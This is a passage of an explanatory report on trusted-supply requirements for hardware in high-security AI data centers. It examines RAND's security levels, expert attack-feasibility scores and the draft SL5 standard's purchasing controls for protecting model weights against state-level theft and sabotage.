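# Trusted-supply requirements proposed for high-security AI data centers

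## Why the origin of hardware matters for protecting AI models

Trusted-supply requirements are rules about whose hardware may enter a data center where a company trains or runs its most capable AI models, or about what a seller must prove before the hardware is installed. RAND, a US research organization, has published security levels that contain such rules. A cross-industry task force has drafted a standard for the highest of those levels, and the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These efforts stem from the worry that a foreign intelligence service might reach a model through a machine that its owner bought and installed in good faith.

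A buyer of such machines cannot see inside most of what arrives. One current rack from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and 36 general-purpose processors, plus network cards, data-processing units and switches. Wccftech's *Here’s a Look at One of the World’s Most Complex AI Systems* puts the rack at about a million components. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, use clusters of hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. At 72 GPUs to a rack, even 100,000 GPUs fill nearly 1,400 racks, which contain more than a billion components. The buyer can check the quantity delivered and test the machines, but opening a chip to look at its circuits generally destroys it. The designs are also trade secrets,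 so an outsider would have little to compare the circuits with.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They hold its abilities, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains their appeal to a thief partly by the cost of training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both models are now several generations old. A thief who steals the weights avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research. The thief still needs the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and the computing to run the model, which RAND then estimated at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

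Nobody can recall a stolen model, because anyone who has the file can copy it, and the developer's usual controls, such as closing an account or monitoring what users ask, work only on machines the developer runs. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of the Security Level 5 task force, adds that a thief can remove the developer's safety training. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak involved tampered hardware, so these cases show that leaks are permanent but are not evidence about supply chains.

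The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so nobody can memorize them, and IAPS notes that they are harder to smuggle out unnoticed than an idea or a few lines of code. Encryption also helps protect them while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But an accelerator can only compute with numbers it can read, so the weights must be unencrypted somewhere in the hardware during use. Confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area that the host computer cannot read, reduces that exposure but does not eliminate it, because the owner still has to trust the chip that provides the protection.

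### The parts that could betray a server

The accelerator, usually a GPU, is the chip that does most of the AI computation. It holds the weights in its memory in usable form and has more direct access to them than any other part. The host processor runs the operating system and assigns jobs to the accelerators. The network card moves data between servers, often reading and writing memory directly without going through the host processor. It also provides the connection to other machines that a thief needs most.

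The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's board that lets administrators switch the server on and off, monitor its temperature and repair it remotely. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that the BMC works independently of the operating system, uses its own network, and can change start-up settings and install firmware. A compromised BMC may affect more than its own server. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns in *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) that a compromise of the management layer can spread across a whole cluster.

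All these parts run firmware, the low-level software stored in a hardware part to start and control it. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats to an AI data center, because firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges and the tampering survives reinstalling the system or even replacing the disk. Accidental flaws in firmware can also give attackers a way in. RAND lists a breach of the board maker Gigabyte that revealed firmware flaws endangering millions of data-center servers.

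The owner has to trust every accelerator, network card and switch, along with its firmware. The owner is also in a weak position to demand proof because, as FAI observes, only a few vendors sell the key AI parts.

### One server from design to repair

An implant is a malicious change to hardware or firmware made before or during delivery. Different people could make one at different stages of the server's life.

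Engineers at a chip company write most of a chip's design, but they commonly license ready-made circuit blocks and rely on design software from other firms. A dishonest engineer, or an intruder with edit access to the files, could add a few circuits among billions, and every chip made from that design would carry them.

A fabrication plant prints the design onto silicon wafers. Staff who handle the patterns or the process could alter the chip there, but they would need to understand someone else's design well enough to change it without breaking it. This makes fabrication one of the hardest stages to attack. It is also one of the hardest for a buyer to examine later.

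Next, a packaging plant joins the accelerator to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single sealed unit and tests it. Around this stage, a manufacturer may also load the secret keys for the root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its identity keys and supports its other security checks. Anyone who copies those keys can later pass off another device as the genuine one without altering the chip.

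During board assembly, a contract manufacturer mounts processors, network chips, the management controller and the memory chips that hold firmware. A worker or manager there could substitute a part or load altered firmware without needing a chip factory. System builders then install the boards in racks with cabling, power and cooling, and often update the firmware. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* names more than two dozen companies that supply systems, software or storage for the current NVIDIA rack, including Dell, HPE, Foxconn and Quanta. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, counts more than 350 factory sites in the rack's supply chain.

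After the rack leaves the factory, freight handlers, warehouse staff and customs officers all handle it, and an intelligence service can work through any of them, with or without their knowledge. The opportunity is short, but the attacker may know from the paperwork which customer will receive the rack, which a factory worker usually does not know.

Even a lab that vetted its first delivery perfectly would still be taking in unfamiliar hardware a week later, because data centers need constant repair. Guo and Tomlinson write that at the density of a large AI data center, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. Spare parts continually arrive, technicians open cabinets to work on the equipment, and manufacturers issue firmware updates.

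How far tampering spreads depends on the stage of the supply chain where it happens. A change to the design reaches every buyer, quite possibly including the attacker's own country. An attacker who tampers with a shipment instead affects one customer and leaves fewer altered copies for anyone to find.

### Theft, sabotage and cut-off

Most of the proposals focus on preventing theft of the model weights. The weights take up terabytes, and defenders can watch for that much data leaving the building. A hardware implant, however, could help an attacker without transmitting all of it. RAND notes that many experts think it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel, meaning signals such as electrical or radio emissions from the hardware, but that an attacker could use one to extract the much smaller key that decrypts the weights. The attacker would still need another way to obtain the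 encrypted file.

Sabotage, unlike theft, doesn't require getting data out of the facility, so an implant that corrupts a training run or disables machines on a certain date could work even on a completely isolated network. Thiergart argues that the incentive for sabotage grows as rivals draw level and begin to use AI to speed up AI research, when a delay of weeks might decide who leads; covert sabotage that only lowers performance and wastes resources could be enough. This is a forecast about motives, and Thiergart gives no example of such sabotage. The means are less speculative. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong arithmetic result without any error message, and report that many defective chips pass today's manufacturing tests. Where such accidental errors are common, an operator would struggle to recognize deliberate ones.

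An adversary can cut off the supply of hardware without tampering with it. Some data-center components come from China, and IAPS calls this dependence both a chokepoint that an adversary could exploit and a standing risk of tampering. Inspection does not protect against a cut-off, since a part that has not been tampered with may still become unavailable. Only a second source or a stockpile does, so a rule that limits suppliers may make sense for preventing a cut-off even where it adds little protection against theft. Such a rule may also make the supply problem worse if it leaves the buyer with a single approved factory.

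### What the public record contains

Operation Rubicon is the clearest case of a corrupted supplier. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and RAND recounts that they used it to gain access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades. Because they owned the manufacturer, they did not need to intercept deliveries, and choosing a specialist firm from a neutral country did not protect the customers.

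A compromised supplier can unknowingly spread an attack to its customers. Intruders placed malicious code in an update that SolarWinds, a US software company, then sent to customers as its own. The affected organizations included Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which supply AI companies, as well as the Pentagon and the US government's cybersecurity agency. Although this attack used a software update, hardware makers distribute firmware updates in the same way.

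The evidence for hardware implants in modern AI servers is much thinner. RAND's catalogue includes an alleged case of Chinese tampering with computer hardware that gave access to the servers of leading US companies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a short list of known cases is not reassuring. But their accounts don't establish how often implants occur, and any number put on the risk is a guess.

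### Grading the attacker and the defense

To deal with this uncertainty, RAND graded attackers by their resources and defined each level of protection by the attacker it should stop. Each operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, describes a single operation, and each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is matched to one of these capacities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reproduces both scales unchanged.

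| Grade | The attacker | The protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | OC1 is an amateur attempt: about one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000. | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts. |
| 2 | OC2 is a professional's opportunistic effort: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000. | SL2 can likely thwart most such efforts. |
| 3 | OC3 is a crime syndicate with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access. | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders. |
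| 4 | OC4 is a standard operation by a leading cyber power: about 100 people of varied professions, a year, up to $10 million and the help of a state. | SL4 can likely thwart most such operations. |
| 5 | OC5 is a top-priority operation by the most capable states: about 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years and up to $1 billion. | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations. |

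The wording weakens in the last row, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart", and RAND said in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. SL5 also addresses rarer attacks than SL4 does. The leading cyber nations can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

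The origin of hardware matters mainly for attackers toward the top of this scale. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged hardware much harder to compromise than software for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the physical access, the factory relationships or the patience. The specialists in RAND's earlier study disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, especially for OC4 and OC5 attackers. The hardware requirements at each security level are based on these divided opinions.

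### Two reasons to trust a part

Trusted supply means hardware whose makers, handlers and route to the buyer have passed a stated test. There are two quite different kinds of test, and people often call hardware that passes either kind "trusted".

Some buyers trust a part because of who made it. Their evidence is its provenance, the record of who designed, made, assembled and transported it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries, tells organizations to identify their suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors. Buyers can use such a list to exclude a company or a country, but it provides little evidence of what any particular device contains.

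Some buyers trust a part because someone has checked it. ExecutiveGov's *NSA cybersecurity guidance recommends TPM requirements for government NSS* describes the US National Security Agency's advice that departments running national security systems carry out acceptance tests on servers and other computers. The tests use a small security chip in each machine and platform certificates, in which the maker records what the machine should contain. Machines already in service can be checked through attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and the firmware it is running.

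Most of these checks still depend on trusting the maker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that checksums and digital signatures verify a dataset only against its source and cannot detect changes made before publication. A platform certificate has the same limit. It can expose a part swapped in a warehouse, but it would not have exposed a rigged Crypto AG machine, which would have matched its maker's records.

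## What RAND's security levels ask of hardware suppliers

RAND's security levels base trust in a part on both who made it and an examination of the part itself, but they introduce these requirements at different levels. Up to SL3, a lab mainly judges the companies it buys from. At SL4, someone also has to examine the hardware, and at SL5, an outside authority has to vouch for anything the lab did not develop itself. These requirements are only a sentence or two each, so what they demand depends heavily on how words such as "reputable" and "reliable" are interpreted.

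### How RAND arrived at the levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and six were national security officials who specialize in information security. The rest were six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts with experience at frontier labs, and two insider-threat specialists. There was no separate group for chip designers or server makers.

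RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, from the interviews and published sources. It included a vector if it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that never became public. The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if further steps remain.

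Four of the scores RAND published bear on hardware:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organization uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Vendors with access to information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate backdoors in the algorithms, protocols or products that control access | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Breaking through a device's physical protections | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

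Measures against an attack begin at the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 for that attack. Tampered equipment falls under the top row, which reaches 2 at OC2, so checks on suppliers begin at SL2. Drilling into a protected chip or freezing its memory to read the keys doesn't score above 1 until OC4, so defenses against those attacks begin at SL4.

The top row covers much more than tampered hardware, so it doesn't mean that a leading cyber power succeeds with tampered hardware more than four times in five. The category includes GPUs, but also printers, wiring, operating systems and chat software. One of RAND's examples is the breach of the retailer Target, where intruders got in through the heating and cooling system. An attacker needs only one weak product among hundreds. A deliberate backdoor in a product that controls access is arguably closer to a rigged chip, and it scores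 2 even for OC5.

The scores also do not explain why the hardware rules tighten between SL4 and SL5, since the equipment row shows a 5 for both attackers. The rule determines where protection starts, but RAND decided how strict that protection should be through rounds of consultation with the experts, and the SL5 limit on hardware providers is not based on a calculation. The scores do not show how much any supplier rule would reduce the risk, because they assume a target with roughly SL1 protection, and RAND did not score the attacks again with the stronger measures in place.

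### Judging the seller, from SL1 to SL3

SL1 sets no conditions for hardware suppliers, and its only reputation check applies to software. At this level, devices with sensitive access should have a modern design, for example from the past four years, so that they include a root of trust and other standard defenses against malicious code.

At SL2, the lab's security team reviews all new vendors and suppliers, whose security standards must meet the lab's requirements. The lab must also install security updates, including firmware updates, on production systems within 21 days. At SL3, the deadline for critical updates falls to seven days. Fast updating closes known flaws but leaves little time to examine each update, and the SolarWinds intruders got in through an update.

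SL3 contains the first rule about where hardware comes from. The lab has to buy all its work devices, including servers and peripherals, from providers that a review has found "relatively secure". RAND suggests looking, for example, for reputable, independent companies that face no allegations of espionage or of undermining security.

SL3 also requires the lab to validate that a supplier's security is commensurate with its own if the supplier's employees, code or services could reach sensitive material. On a narrow reading, this covers suppliers such as a contractor who administers the lab's servers. Taken literally, it also covers firmware suppliers, because firmware is code and a GPU's firmware runs on the chip that holds the weights. The GPU maker would then have to protect itself as well as an SL3 lab does, and so would whoever wrote the firmware for the server's management controller.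 RAND does not choose between these readings, but its summary of SL3 favors the broader one, since it calls for monitoring and securing the full supply chain, "be it software, hardware, or the air conditioners".

Many labs would have to rely on a cloud company to apply the sourcing rules, because a lab that rents computing does not usually choose who makes the servers. At SL3, the machines that store weights must be used only for that purpose and not shared with other customers. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation needed at SL4, though a more specialized service might.

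### Examining the hardware at SL4

SL4 requires auditing the source code of all hardware used in devices and validating that the hardware is secure. RAND adds that network cards and GPUs "are currently a particularly large gap". These parts also matter most for theft.

The requirement does not specify which code the auditor should read. Firmware is the obvious candidate, but engineers also write much of a chip's design as code, and the lab would learn little about one from an audit of the other. An audit of either could expose a backdoor written into that code, but it would not show that the factory followed the design or that the firmware on a delivered card matches the audited source. Every firmware update would also need a new audit, which would be hard to fit within a seven-day deadline.

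Other SL4 measures aim to make the lab less dependent on general-purpose hardware, which RAND no longer counts as trusted at the points most critical to security. Traffic between the protected machines and the outside world must pass through simple, specialized devices that cannot run arbitrary code. Hardware limits, such as low-bandwidth cables, must also keep each year's total output to a small fraction of the size of the weights. RAND suggests 5 percent, which is 50 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model.

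At that rate a tampered GPU would need 20 years to send out a full copy by this route, although RAND warns that a thief could get a useful compressed or partial copy much sooner. This protection works wherever the GPU came from. The lab still has to trust the devices that enforce the limit, but these are far simpler than a GPU and easier to examine.

### What SL5 adds

RAND words its SL5 rule on hardware providers slightly differently in two places. The overview table limits the lab to hardware that it develops internally or gets from "an extremely reliable source". The detailed appendix requires thorough and continuous vetting of any outside hardware, plus a recommendation from highly reliable, well-informed and discriminating sources. RAND's example is a short list of highly trusted providers from the national security community.

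The table requires the maker itself to be extremely reliable, while the appendix allows any maker that a reliable adviser has vetted and approved. A lab that could buy only from extremely reliable makers might find none selling suitable GPUs, whereas an approved list could include a commercial GPU company that already makes them in volume. The appendix is the better guide because RAND put the full details there.

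The exemption for hardware developed internally also leaves a gap, because the rule does not explicitly cover the other companies a lab normally needs to fabricate, package and assemble its chips. A lab that designs its own accelerator would still know exactly what the chip should contain, which is an advantage over buying a design the supplier keeps secret.

SL5 also calls for formal verification of the hardware components critical to the weights' security, meaning a mathematical proof that each component's design meets its specification. Such a proof is more realistic for a small device that guards an external connection than for an entire GPU. It covers only the design, so it would not detect changes made to a chip during manufacture.

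At SL5, the weights stay on an isolated network during training. RAND recommends meticulously inspecting every device on that network, for instance once a week, for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorized additions. These inspections could reveal tampering with a board or cabinet, but not a change inside a sealed chip.

For models that customers are using, RAND proposes a kind of hardware it had not seen anywhere. It would resemble a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores secret keys and uses them without releasing them. The new device would store a model's weights and run or fine-tune the model without being able to output the weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on a conversation with two of the study's authors, lists such hardware among the measures that could take five years to put in place. A lab could not have reached SL5 in 2024 by choosing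 suppliers more carefully, because some of the hardware it needed was not for sale.

### One ordinary server at three levels

Suppose a lab orders a standard server with eight GPUs. A well-known American company designed the GPUs, and a foreign factory made them. A contract manufacturer assembled the boards, another company supplied the network cards, and yet another wrote the management controller's firmware.

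At SL3, the server probably passes if the lab reviews only the companies named on the main parts, because those companies are reputable, independent of one another and free of espionage allegations. The result is uncertain if the review must also cover everyone whose code could reach the weights. The lab would then need evidence about the security of the firmware company, with which it may have no contract. The server could fail because a small firmware supplier has never faced an outside security test, even though nothing is wrong with the machine.

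The server fails at SL4 unless its makers submit the source code for audit. The lab can fix some of the other problems alone by removing the wireless parts, sealing the USB ports and putting specialized devices between the server and the outside world. But it cannot audit code it does not have, so a lab could spend heavily on its building and staff and still miss SL4 because a vendor refuses to cooperate.

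The failed audit still counts against the server at SL5, because RAND's levels are cumulative. SL5 also requires a recommendation from a highly reliable source. If the national security community put this server model on a list of trusted hardware, the lab would meet this requirement without changing the machine. The lab would still have to decide which of the server's parts count as "key components" and obtain formal proofs for them. Even an approved server could hold the weights only inside the isolated network. To serve customers, the lab would need the new security-module hardware instead.

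### What the levels leave undefined

RAND names no country whose hardware a lab should avoid. Its SL3 rule is based on allegations against companies, so a part from a reputable company's Chinese factory could pass. The rule doesn't specify who must make an allegation, or how strong the evidence should be, before a lab drops a supplier. Two points in RAND's report could support judging suppliers by the governments they answer to. Its catalogue of past attacks includes alleged Chinese efforts to use Huawei and ZTE against critical US operations, and it notes that governments may compel suppliers to cooperate by law or through secret agreements.

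No level includes a test of a supplier's reliability. "Relatively secure", "commensurate" and "highly trusted" all require judgment, and two competent security teams could judge the same supplier differently. RAND published the levels as benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A lab that claims to have reached SL3 is therefore reporting its own interpretation unless it also says which suppliers it reviewed and how.

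The study deals only with the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND acknowledges that protecting a model's integrity and availability matters but leaves it out, so the levels were not designed to stop an implant that corrupts a training run or shuts machines down. Some measures, such as vetting suppliers, may still help prevent such implants, but the limits on output would not. If sabotage is the main worry, the origin of the hardware matters more than the 2024 levels suggest.

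The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3, but they disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, the audits and approved lists are an unnecessary expense, and if the second is right, they may achieve very little. The experts found it easier to agree on which measures to include than on which contribute most to security. The SL5 hardware rule therefore has some expert backing as part of a package of measures, but the study does not estimate what it would achieve alone.

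### What RAND has added since 2024

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their report on protecting research ideas in July 2026. It keeps the 2024 hardware measures, since a lab has to meet a suitable security level for its weights before adding protections for its ideas. The report draws on 20 experts, this time including hardware security specialists. The experts also rated how well the proposed measures would counter each attack, and the 2024 study had no such ratings.

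At the third of the new levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want labs to periodically select some of their sensitive devices for deep inspection. Inspectors would audit the firmware and settings and, where appropriate, take the device apart or strip it layer by layer to look for hidden radios, storage or keystroke recorders. The SL3 benchmark for weights includes sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices, but no inspections this intrusive. Inspecting a sample works best against tampering that affects many devices, because the lab may well miss a single altered one.

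The fourth level adds independent verification of the hardware supply chain, so the judgment no longer rests with the lab and its sellers. It also requires labs to replace hardware at short, fixed intervals. Frequent replacement limits how long an implant can operate, but it also gives attackers more deliveries to target and increases demand for whatever trusted hardware exists.

At the fifth level, labs divide their most sensitive research into compartments and buy the equipment for each through a separate procurement channel. Separate channels limit the damage if a hostile state has compromised some supply chains but not all. They protect against tampering by a distributor or an assembly plant, but they help much less if every channel's GPUs come from the same designer and factory, which is likely when so few vendors sell the key parts. The approach is also hard to combine with the short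 list of trusted providers from 2024, because a lab would need several approved sources for the same part.

Experts still disagreed in the new study. Those with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned whether advanced physical protections, such as rooms shielded against electronic emissions, were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential for defending against states. The same divide may have contributed to the 2024 dispute over SL4 and SL5, but RAND did not break down those opinions by profession.

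Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that might eventually need the top two levels to start planning now for the measures that take longest, including supply-chain verification. Some measures may be impossible without government help. The new levels are also only benchmarks.

RAND has begun work on a standard for SL3. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centers lists a talk by Jair Aguirre of RAND titled "RAND SL3 Standard", in the same session as one on the task force's draft for SL5. SL3 is a sensible place to begin because the experts were close to agreement on it and ordinary commercial hardware can plausibly meet it. But a phrase like "reputable and independent" is too vague for an auditor to check a server against, so a usable standard would have to specify how far down the supply chain a lab must look and what evidence a supplier must produce.

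## What the draft Security Level 5 standard tells buyers to do

RAND described SL5's hardware rules in a few sentences and didn't say how a lab would show that it had met them. The SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that labs can follow when they build and buy. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* version 0.1, in March 2026. The draft sets detailed purchasing rules for accelerators but refers buyers to an older federal guide for nearly everything else.

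### The Task Force and its draft

The Task Force is a non-profit project founded in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports about 50 participants. By the time of the draft, the technical track alone had 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-center operators. A separate track of executives, which included chip providers, gave strategic direction.

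When the draft came out, 19 people had agreed to let the Task Force name them, including the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency. Being named doesn't imply that they endorse the draft. None of the 19 is listed as working for a company that sells AI accelerators, although meeting the draft standard would require more from those companies than from any other supplier.

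The draft assumes RAND's OC5 attacker, a top-priority state operation. It goes beyond the 2024 levels by covering the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy, which brings sabotage into scope. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a lab would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could better tolerate a network with no outside connections.

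The Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months is too short to build a shielded facility or redesign a chip, so Version 0.1 covers only the work that has to start years ahead. A lab that follows it will spend money before knowing whether it will need SL5.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of numbered security requirements, called controls. Many controls have blanks for the user to fill in, such as how often to review a supplier. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce NIST's wording, add their own guidance and sometimes fill in the blanks. Of the draft's 43 controls, 14 deal with acquisition (their codes begin with SA) or supply-chain risk (SR).

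The guidance for ten of those 14 is to apply another NIST publication, SP 800-161, usually with a sentence on what to take from it. The other four are mostly about accelerators. There are no specific purchasing rules for network cards, switches or management controllers, even though RAND had singled out network cards, along with GPUs, as a particularly large gap.

*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (NIST SP 800-161; Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is mainly for federal agencies, but private companies may use it voluntarily. NIST updated it in November 2024. It consists largely of things an organization "should" do, scaled to its own view of its risks, so a lab that applies it faithfully still has most of the decisions to make.

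### Listing and judging the suppliers

The purchase starts with an inventory of suppliers (SR-13). For each supplier, the lab records the contract, the product, the system that uses it and how critical that system is. NIST's wording covers only tier-one suppliers, such as prime contractors, and lets the organization decide which suppliers are tier-one. Thiergart and colleagues ask for an inventory of "all suppliers" but keep NIST's tier-one wording directly above that guidance.

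For the eight-GPU server described earlier, a tier-one inventory could list only the server maker. A list of all suppliers would also include the GPU designer, the foreign factory, the board assembler and the company that wrote the management controller's firmware.

Version 0.1 leaves out SR-4, NIST's separate control for provenance, along with most of the other controls in the SR family. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*, a page from the federal program that approves cloud services, lists 27 SR controls and enhancements, of which the draft uses eight. (SR-13 comes from SP 800-161 instead.) According to *SR Supply Chain Risk Management*, myctrl.tools' index of Defense Department cloud requirements, SR-4 is part of Impact Level 6 (IL6). The Task Force plans to build its complete standard on IL6, so that standard will probably include SR-4. Until then, a lab could follow every SR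 control in the draft without recording which factory made its GPUs.

Next the lab assesses each supplier (SR-6). Thiergart and colleagues want the assessment to be rigorous and continuous, and to judge every supplier by the same criteria, including security, resilience and trustworthiness. Boyens and colleagues add that the lab should consider any relevant information and record where it came from. They also want buyers to watch for changes of ownership after signing, because a supplier that passed its review may later merge with a company that would have failed.

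SP 800-161 includes a sample form for these assessments. The assessor grades the threat to the supplier, the supplier's vulnerability and the impact if the supplier fails. A supplier with moderate grades for threat and vulnerability is rated moderately likely to cause trouble. If that supplier's failure would be critical, the overall risk is high. The buyer then decides whether to accept that risk.

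An SL5 lab would need to change the form before using it, because it rates vulnerability by how easily an attacker "with moderate capabilities" could exploit it. A firmware company might score well on that scale and still be unable to defend itself against an OC5 operation. Boyens and colleagues offer the text only as a sample, but the draft standard contains no replacement.

The lab should also avoid depending on one source (SR-3(1)). Thiergart and colleagues ask for diverse suppliers of critical parts "where feasible", and for other safeguards where the market offers too little choice. That exception will probably cover accelerators, because few companies sell them. Boyens and colleagues also tell buyers to look for single points of failure further down the supply chain, which could include a factory that makes chips for two GPU brands.

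The draft's one firm rule on supplier diversity covers encryption devices, which are much simpler than GPUs. Traffic between two buildings on an SL5 network must pass through at least two of these devices in a row, from different manufacturers (SC-29), so an attacker who has compromised one manufacturer still has to get past the other's encryption. This works for encryption devices because several companies can make them and the two don't need to cooperate closely, but a lab can't protect a GPU by putting a second one behind it.

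### Passing duties down the chain

A lab signs contracts with only a few of the companies that make its hardware. It tries to bind the others through flow-down, a contract term that requires a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. Under SR-3(3), the security terms in the lab's main contracts must also appear in the subcontracts.

SP 800-161 calls for the lab's terms to be passed to "relevant" subcontractors, and for the lab to research more distant companies before awarding the contract. That research may warn the lab about a firmware company, but it places no duty on the company. This is more modest than binding companies four or five steps away, which Thiergart and colleagues' mention of "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers" might suggest.

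Developer screening (SA-21) is a good test of flow-down because Boyens and colleagues specifically want it written into contracts and passed to any subcontractor with access to the development work. For example, a lab worried about the firmware of the management controller in its servers could draft a clause requiring the supplier to screen every engineer able to change that firmware, and to put the same duty on any subcontractor it hires for that work.

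The lab's contract is with the server maker. If the server maker doesn't screen its own engineers, the lab can reject the servers, withhold payment or sue. The server maker buys its boards from another company and copies the screening clause into that contract. If the board supplier ignores the clause, the server maker can sue it, but the lab, which isn't a party to that contract, can ordinarily hold only the server maker responsible.

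The board supplier licenses the firmware from a specialist company that sells to much of the industry on standard terms. The specialist refuses the clause. The board supplier has little reason to drop a good source to please its customer's customer, so it signs without the clause. The lab can directly enforce the clause only in the first contract, and the clause ends with the second, one step short of the engineers the lab wanted screened.

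A lab with enough buying power could do better by insisting on its own right to enforce the board supplier's promise, or by contracting directly with the firmware company. Suppliers would find it harder to refuse several labs using the same clause than one, which is a good argument for an industry standard even if the first version is vague.

Contracts have limits even when they bind every supplier in the chain. Boyens and colleagues suggest that a buyer check a contractor's screening by requesting summary data, from which the lab would learn how many engineers passed but little about how carefully the contractor screened them. A contract also gives little protection if a supplier's government secretly orders it to cooperate, a possibility RAND raised in 2024. If the weights are stolen, winning damages won't get them back.

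Thiergart and colleagues go further than SP 800-161 on screening. They want each outside developer assigned one of the five sensitivity levels used for the lab's own staff. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. People at the top two levels, and their references, are also interviewed. Screening recurs every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

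A lab can require this vetting of its own employees. Applying it to a chip designer would mean that an outside company's engineers have to go through a customer's vetting process, and perhaps separate ones for several customers. The draft doesn't explain why a chip designer would agree to this. It also says that private vetting is inherently limited and may need government help. It sets no citizenship rule, although NIST's discussion of SA-21 lists citizenship and nationality as possible criteria.

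### Ordering a chip before its design is final

The most specific purchasing rule (SA-4) says that contracts for accelerators must require security features including a built-in root of trust, memory that the host processor cannot read, encrypted links between chips and the ability to reject unauthorized code. Current commercial accelerators have some of these features, but not all in the form the draft requires.

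A lab can't add the missing features after delivery because engineers have to build them into the chip before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues therefore tell labs to bring their requirements to chip companies while the architecture can still change, and they warn that a buyer can't gain influence over a product plan retroactively. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators in time for SL5 as an open question.

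Under RAND's SL3 rule, as in ordinary procurement, a lab chooses among products on the market, and it rejects those from doubtful companies. SA-4 instead has the lab negotiate over a product that doesn't exist yet, with a company that may not have enough chips to meet demand. A lab that designs its own accelerator has a clear advantage because it can write the requirements into its own plans.

SA-4 also requires the systems that process the protected weights to sit in shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels. A strict requirement would limit which manufacturers buyers can use.

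SP 800-161 adds that the contract should state what evidence will show that the supplier has met each requirement, whether the supplier may use parts from the secondary market, and what happens when a product reaches the end of its life. The lab should also have plans for spare parts and for an alternative source if supply stops. The plan for spares is a security measure because, in a data center where hardware fails daily, a lab without one may have to choose between leaving machines idle and buying from a supplier it hasn't assessed.

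If the risk in a part is unacceptable and no safeguard is good enough, the lab can develop the part itself or commission a custom version (SA-20). Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to keep the source code, build scripts and tests, so that someone else could maintain the part if necessary. That advice comes from SP 800-161, where it concerns custom software. Those files are enough for another firm to take over software, but a firm taking over a custom chip would also need the physical design and a factory able to make it, neither of which the draft mentions.

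### Checking what arrives

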